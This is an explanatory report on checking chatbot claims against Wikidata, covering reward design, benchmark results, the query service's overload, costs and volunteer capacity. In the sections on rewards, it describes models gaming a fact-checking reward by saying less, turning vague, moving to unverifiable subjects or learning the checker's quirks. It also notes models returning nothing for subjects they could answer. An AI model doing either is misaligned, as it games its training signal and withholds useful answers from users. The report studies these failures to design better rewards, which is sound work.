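The most useful answer has the highest penalty. The chatbot can halve the penalty by saying half as much, or avoid it by being vague. It can also switch to claims that the knowledge base can't confirm or refute, and then it makes three times as many errors but gets less than half the penalty. If the checker also wrongly refutes 3% of the true claims it can look up, the penalty for the first answer rises to 0.47, and nearly a quarter of that penalty is for true claims.

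There is some evidence that models do learn to give less information. Ren and colleagues also tested FactTune-FS, an older method that trains a model to prefer answers with a larger share of supported facts. This rewards precision and ignores how much information the answer contains. Averaged over five runs on SimpleQA, wrong answers from the other small model, Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview, fell from 59.5% to 44.3%, but correct answers also fell from 4.8% to 1.6%. With the DeepSeek model, wrong answers barely changed and correct ones fell from 3.2% to 1.7%. These tests don't measure whether the models also became vaguer or moved to obscure subjects.

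Results on BeQu, a benchmark in which models state everything they can about a subject, show that precision alone can be misleading. Precision is the share of a model's triples that the stored documents support, according to the benchmark's automatic judge. Recall is the share of the facts in those documents that the model states.

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.7% | 8.9% |
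| GPT-5.4 | 67.1% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.3% | 34.9% |

GPT-5 Nano has the highest precision of the 20 models that Giordano and Razniewski tested, but it ranks third from last on a score that combines precision and recall. The figures show a trade-off across models, though GPT-5.4 does fairly well on both measures. Because the models differ in size and in many other ways, the figures do not show the effect of training with a fact-checker.

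A single model can also trade precision for recall. Raising Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning effort increased its recall from 17.2% to 30.6% but lowered its precision from 70.8% to 54.2%. It returned nothing for 90 of 500 subjects at low effort and for 15 at high effort. GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 people, possibly because of its safety training. A reward that only penalised refuted claims would favour returning nothing, whether or not the model could have stated the facts correctly.

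BeQu also includes 100 subjects that don't exist, such as the Valdora Strait. GPT-5.4 wrote 213 triples about 22 of them, and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote 1,944 about 43. A checker that used Wikidata would normally find no entry for these subjects and return "not settled", so a penalty for refuted claims would not discourage models from making up such triples.

### Rewards that are harder to game

One remedy is to reward the model for stating relevant true facts as well as for avoiding false ones. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a way to do this without encouraging guesses. Before training, the model answers each question several times, and an outside check keeps only the supported claims. These form a checklist of facts that the model can already state, and it is rewarded for including them. A second reward, for truthfulness, discourages claims beyond what the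 model could already state.

If Wikidata supplied the outside check, the checklist would leave out true facts that Wikidata lacks, and the model would have less reason to mention them. A team that wants good answers about local politicians in India, for example, would need to add facts from other sources.

Rewarding "I don't know" answers also helps, but too much reward would teach the model to decline questions it can answer. To measure this, a team can pick questions the model answered correctly in repeated trials before training and count how many it declines afterwards. Ren and colleagues did not estimate a rate of false refusals, because it is difficult to establish exactly which questions a model can answer.

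A small penalty for claims that Wikidata cannot settle would discourage the chatbot from moving to obscure subjects. But it would also penalize true claims about people who have no entry, and the chatbot might learn to say less about the groups that Wikidata already covers poorly. It is safer to have people label a random sample of the unsettled claims and base the penalty on the errors they find.

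The team also needs to test the model on facts that play no part in training, which it could do by setting aside a random fifth of the subjects. If training cuts the share of false claims from 10% to 4% on the subjects it used, but only to 9% on the others, the model has mostly learned the knowledge base's answers rather than become more accurate in general. The comparison should include the number of claims per answer and the share of claims that the knowledge base can't settle, because a model that writes less or moves to obscure subjects could otherwise seem to have improved.

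The test should use a different checker as well as different facts, since a model can learn the quirks of the checker used in training. The choice of checker affected the results of KnowRL. When Qwen2.5 72B replaced GPT-4o-mini as the judge during training, the smaller DeepSeek model's wrong-answer rate on SimpleQA was 64.3% instead of 57.7%.

Training a model against Wikidata also makes Wikidata less useful for checking that model later. A model rewarded for agreeing with Wikidata's statements learns its mistakes along with its facts, so the two will more often agree when both are wrong. A team that uses Wikidata in training should therefore check the finished model against sources not derived from Wikidata, such as official registers or printed reference works.

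## Cost, upkeep and the limits of scale

A check that works on a few hundred claims may be too slow or too expensive for millions. As people use models more, a checker has to send more queries to the knowledge base and make more paid model calls to prepare them. Volunteers also have more facts to add and keep up to date.

In the WildClaims study, one extractor found about 12 claims per ChatGPT reply. At that rate, a million replies would contain about 12 million claims. With the illustrative shares from the earlier coverage example, 7.2 million of them would fit a triple, 5 million of those would concern a subject with an entry, and the knowledge base could settle 2.5 million. The other extractor found about four claims per reply, which would cut each of these claim counts to a third.

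### Why the public query service came under strain

Anyone can send SPARQL queries to the Wikidata Query Service for free. The service opened in 2015 and runs on the database program Blazegraph. *Wikidata Graph Split and how we address major challenges* reports that Amazon hired Blazegraph's developers soon after Wikidata committed to the program. Bluerasberry, who wrote the article, declares an interest because he works on tools that depend on the service. In the comments, a former Wikimedia developer adds that Blazegraph was the third choice, and that the developers of the second had also taken jobs elsewhere just as Wikimedia was about to choose it.

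Wikidata kept growing on software that nobody maintained. *Getting and hosting your own copy of Wikidata* (Fahl, Holzheim and colleagues, 2022) reports that its data grew from 3 billion triples in early 2018 to 17.2 billion in July 2022. The number of statements is much lower, because the query service stores each statement as several triples, one for the value and others for its rank, qualifiers and references. By 2026, the service had about one serious incident a week, according to Wikidata's *Proposal* for a new database.

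To reduce the load, the Wikimedia Foundation split the data in two. Lubiana, Rasberry and Mietchen report in *The Wikidata Query Service Split and its Impact on the Scholarly Graph* that in August 2025 the part for scholarly articles held about 45 million items and 8.7 billion triples, and the part for everything else held 77 million items and 8.4 billion triples. The foundation kept one server with the full graph for users who needed more time, then switched it off on 20 January 2026 (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Decommission WDQS full graph endpoint (wdqs2009)*).

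The split makes little difference to checking most biographical claims, because people, places and offices are all in the main graph. A claim about who wrote a paper is harder to check, because the paper is in one graph and its author's entry is in the other. A program that queries the wrong graph gets an empty result, just as it would if the fact were missing from Wikidata. Fetching a single item by its number works as before, because only the query service changed.

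The split was meant to relieve the service for only about two years, and the service remained fragile. From 7 to 11 May 2026, it was so overloaded that half of all outside requests timed out at the peak, and six servers gave answers from data more than 20 hours old. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill, and Wikipedia's Donors Are Paying* (2026) reports that engineers took four days to find one of the programs responsible because their sample of one request in 128 had missed it. Their emergency limits also blocked legitimate users. According to Greig, Wikimedia later found that OpenAI's agents had sent hundreds of thousands of queries, which may have contributed to the outage. In its own account of the outage, Wikimedia blames "aggressive web scrapers" without naming OpenAI.

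Checking the million answers in the example would take about 5 million queries. Most would be much simpler than a scraper's, but the service is free and already struggles with its present load, so it is poorly suited to handling them. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Epic*, a list of plans for stabilising the service, includes upper limits for commercial and other heavy users. Digital Journal's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says* (2026) reports that Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's cofounder, wants AI companies to "pay their fair share" of the server costs.

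An overloaded query service can also cause wrong verdicts. It sends results as it finds them, so a response may begin with the code for success even if the query then fails halfway. A Wikimedia engineer explains this on Wikidata's *Report a technical problem/WDQS and Search* page, in reply to a user whose program received broken responses a few times a week. A checker should retry such a query and, if it keeps failing, report that the lookup failed. If the checker treats the failure as an empty result, an outage will look like a drop in Wikidata's coverage.

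### The planned replacement

The Wikimedia Foundation plans to replace Blazegraph by summer 2027. It narrowed the candidates to Virtuoso and QLever, and Wikidata's proposal recommends QLever, which was developed at the University of Freiburg. In spring 2026 the proposal was still open for comments, and Wikimedia's engineers still described the live service as running on Blazegraph.

Some of the evidence for QLever comes from an independent test. In *Benchmarking SPARQL Engines on Wikidata Queries*, Patel-Schneider loaded the full Wikidata data from October 2024 into four database programs on one computer with 192 GB of memory. QLever took about 4.5 hours, while Blazegraph took more than ten days and its first attempt failed. The table shows results on 298 queries from the public service's logs.

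| | QLever | Blazegraph |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 0.10 seconds | 0.51 seconds |
| Average time | 4.6 seconds | 12.6 seconds |
| Queries that ended in an error | 3 | 31 |

The computer ran these queries one after another on data that did not change. A public service has to answer many people at once while editors keep changing the data, and a commenter under Bluerasberry's article suspects that rapid changes will slow QLever more than Blazegraph. Some evidence suggests that QLever can at least keep up with the edits. Scholia, which builds profiles of researchers from Wikidata, moved to a QLever copy of the full graph, and *Rescuing Scholia #3* reported in February 2026 that this copy updates live.

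The move took work, because Scholia's roughly 400 queries relied on features that only Blazegraph offers. Wikidata's constraint checker needs similar changes, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Update WikibaseQualityConstraint (WBQC) to use the new query service backend*. A team building a checker now can avoid most of this work by writing its query templates in standard SPARQL. The earlier query about Angela Merkel is already in standard SPARQL, although another service may require a few extra lines to define its prefixes.

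### Running a private copy

A team that checks millions of claims can run its own copy of Wikidata, which also gives it the dated snapshot it needs for repeatable verdicts. Fahl and colleagues ran the database program QLever on a used €400 server with 128 GB of memory, plus a €350 disk. Their fastest import took 22 hours. They also rented a cloud server for another database program, but switched to their own hardware because the rental cost about €50 a day. These are 2022 prices, but the hardware is within a small organisation's budget.

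Upkeep is the harder part. Fahl and colleagues had a series of problems with their QLever server and concluded that a full day for each update was too much for personal use. Loading is faster now, and Wikimedia publishes new data every week, so a weekly refresh is realistic. A week's delay can help, since editors will have removed much of the obvious vandalism by then.

OpenLink Software's *Announcing Wikidata Truthy Release 2025-11* (2025) describes a smaller copy of the data, with 8.1 billion triples, that leaves out qualifiers, ranks and references. A checker could use it to confirm where Merkel was born, but not when she was chancellor, because those dates are stored as qualifiers. A better way to save space is to keep the qualifiers and drop the scholarly articles, which make up more than half of the full data.

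Teams that don't want to run a server can use Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's service for commercial users. It lets them look up a complete item by its number, which is enough for most checks. Free accounts have some access, and paying customers can also receive every edit as it happens. The service does not yet offer dated snapshots of Wikidata, so a team would have to save each item it uses.

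### What a million answers would cost to check

Published costs for a complete check of this kind are hard to find, so this estimate uses illustrative prices of $1 per million tokens (word fragments) that a model reads and $4 per million it writes. The model extracts the claims from each answer in one call, reading 1,000 tokens and writing 400. In a further call for each claim that fits a triple, it picks the right entry and property from a list of candidates, reading 500 tokens and writing 20. The program then looks up the statement in a private copy of the knowledge base on a rented server, which takes a tenth of a second per query.

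| Step | Number | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the claims | 1 million answers | $0.0026 | $2,600 |
| Choose the entry and property | 7.2 million claims | $0.00058 | $4,200 |
| Look up the statement | 5 million queries | $0.00008 | $400 |
| All steps | | | $7,200 |

The model calls account for about 94% of the cost. The extraction price seems realistic, because the GPTKB crawl with GPT-4.1 cost about $0.0023 per reply of about 16 triples.

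Choosing the entry and property is the most expensive step because it takes a call for every claim. With the extractor that finds only four claims per answer, this step would cost about $1,400, roughly half as much as extraction. Extraction could easily cost more than the table shows, though. A method such as Claimify works sentence by sentence. If a program resends the full instructions with each of ten sentences, the model processes about ten times as much input.

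A small model on a team's own hardware may be able to do this work. In *Wikidata Search Traces*, Langlais (2026) tested models on 100 questions that required exploring a fixed copy of Wikidata. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model running on a single graphics processor, answered 60 correctly when each query result went straight into its prompt, and 74 when it could store the results and read only the parts it needed. That is still too many mistakes for a checker, but some of the questions required several steps, and matching one name to an entry is easier.

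Checking the same answers by web search would cost about $85,000 including extraction, or 12 times as much as using the knowledge base. This assumes that searches cost $5 per thousand and that a model reads 1,500 tokens of results and writes 100 for each claim, which comes to $0.0069 for each of the 12 million claims before extraction. Even if the searches were free, the total would be about $25,000, because a model would still have to read the results.

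But web search also settles more claims. In the test by Song and colleagues, people could settle 58% of claims using up to ten Google results per claim. If a model did as well, each settled claim would cost about 1.2 cents with web search, compared with 0.3 cents with the knowledge base, which would narrow the cost gap from 12 times to about four.

Checking claims against the knowledge base first, then searching the web for those it leaves unsettled, would cost about $73,000, only 15% less than searching for every claim. To save much more, a team has to choose which unsettled claims are worth a search.

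### Whether volunteers can keep up

About 24,000 people edit Wikidata each month without pay, so the table doesn't include their work. If bots make nine-tenths of all edits, these volunteers make perhaps 86,000 a day.

In the example, 4.7 million claims can be written as triples, but Wikidata has no value to check them against. Many will be duplicates, and some will be false. If one in ten is a distinct, true fact, volunteers would have to add about 470,000 facts, which is more than five days of all human editing on Wikidata. A popular chatbot probably gives a million answers in much less time than that. The new facts would also need upkeep. If editors added 100,000 local officials who each serve five years, they would have to update about 20,000 entries every year.

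Wikidata's growth has slowed since the years when its data multiplied. Patel-Schneider gives 117 million items for May 2025, and the counts by Ghosh and colleagues add up to about 123 million for July 2026, which is 5% more. Rounded figures from Lubiana and colleagues come to 122 million for August 2025, which would mean growth of less than 1% from then to July 2026.

Limited server capacity is part of the reason, along with a shortage of volunteers. Bluerasberry writes that Wikidata has turned away institutions and large data projects for ten years because its servers couldn't cope. Heavy use can also slow existing work. In July 2026, users reported on Wikidata's page for technical problems that bots following the rules had to stop editing because the system had fallen so far behind. A checker that overloads the public service can therefore delay the updates it depends on.

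Better servers would therefore help with curation as well as queries. Money may not be the main obstacle, since the Wikimedia Foundation and its endowment hold at least $300 million, according to a commenter under Bluerasberry's article. Bulk imports also make much better use of volunteers' time, since one import from an official register can add every mayor in a country.

But the tools for such imports often depend on one or two people. Harvest Templates, which copies data from Wikipedia into Wikidata, went without updates from 2021 until another volunteer rewrote it in October 2026 (Magnus, 2026, *Reaping the harvest*). By default, the new version won't add a statement that someone has removed before, so an import doesn't bring back errors that editors have fixed.

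Volunteers can't add every fact that people ask chatbots about, and trying to would be a poor use of their time. A list of the missing facts that people ask about most often would help them a lot, and AI companies are well placed to supply one.

### Letting models fill the gaps

Language models could fill the gaps in Wikidata much faster than people. GPT-4.1 generated 100 million triples for $14,000. But if a model writes the entries from memory, Wikidata is no longer an independent check on that model.

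Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 claims, 5% of them false, and 250 can be checked against Wikidata. The model behind the chatbot then writes the entries needed to check another 250. Coverage doubles to 50%, but the checker catches no more errors than before, because the model's claims will match the entries it wrote. The checker now labels about 12 more false claims "supported" instead of "not settled". Entries written by a different model would contradict some of these claims, but models often make the same mistakes.

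The risk is much smaller if the model copies facts from a source instead of recalling them. It could read an official register and propose a statement, with the supporting passage attached. A person could then accept or reject it. At two minutes each, reviewing 470,000 proposals would take about 16,000 hours, or 40 minutes for each of Wikidata's monthly volunteers. The volunteers could do this once, but they couldn't repeat it for every million answers.

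A team should keep unreviewed statements in a separate database or label them so that a checker can filter them out. It can still use them to decide which claims to look into, but it should not count them towards coverage, because then the easiest way to raise coverage would be to let the model check itself.

### Which claims should go where

Each method should get the claims for which its answers are worth the cost. The table gives a reasonable starting point.

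| Claim | First check | If that doesn't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A stable fact about a subject with an entry, such as a birthplace | Knowledge base | Web search if the claim matters |
| A comparison of recorded values, such as two rivers' lengths | Knowledge base, with code for the calculation | Web search |
| A current office-holder | Knowledge base, if the copy is recent enough | Web search |
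| An event from the past few days | Web search | A note that the claim is unconfirmed |
| A cause, an influence or a disputed attribution | Web search | A person with knowledge of the field |
| A claim that could do serious harm, such as a drug dose or an accusation of a crime | Specialist base or web search | A person, before anyone relies on it |
| An opinion or ordinary advice | None | None |

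People can't review every refutation at this scale. The checker in the earlier example refuted 24 of every 1,000 claims. At that rate, 12 million claims would produce 288,000 refutations, which would take 24,000 hours to review at five minutes each. Searching the web for the same claims would cost about $2,000 at the prices above. The search can clear many of the false alarms, leaving people to review the claims where a mistake would matter most.

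A person should also check some claims that no rule has selected for review. Otherwise the team won't find out which errors the checker misses, since most of them are among the claims it neither confirms nor refutes.

### How large the random sample should be

To estimate what share of a group of claims is false, a team needs a random sample of about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ E²,

where p is the share it expects to be false, E is the margin of error it can accept, and 1.96 is the standard factor for 95% confidence.

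In the example, 9.5 million claims are still unsettled after the knowledge base check. If the team expects 5% of them to be false and wants a margin of two percentage points, it needs

n = 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 457 claims.

If two people each spend five minutes on every claim, the audit takes about 76 hours of work. A result of 5% would mean that between about 285,000 and 665,000 of the unsettled claims are false. That range is wide, but narrow enough for deciding whether the problem is worth spending money on. Halving the margin of error to one percentage point would require checking four times as many claims.

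The required sample size hardly depends on the size of the whole collection, so 457 claims would also be enough for a billion answers. But the team needs a sample that large for every group it wants to measure separately. If 5% of the 457 claims are false, the sample contains only about 23 false claims. If nine of those concern local politicians, the team has good reason to draw a second sample of claims about local politicians, and to send more of those claims to web search in the meantime.
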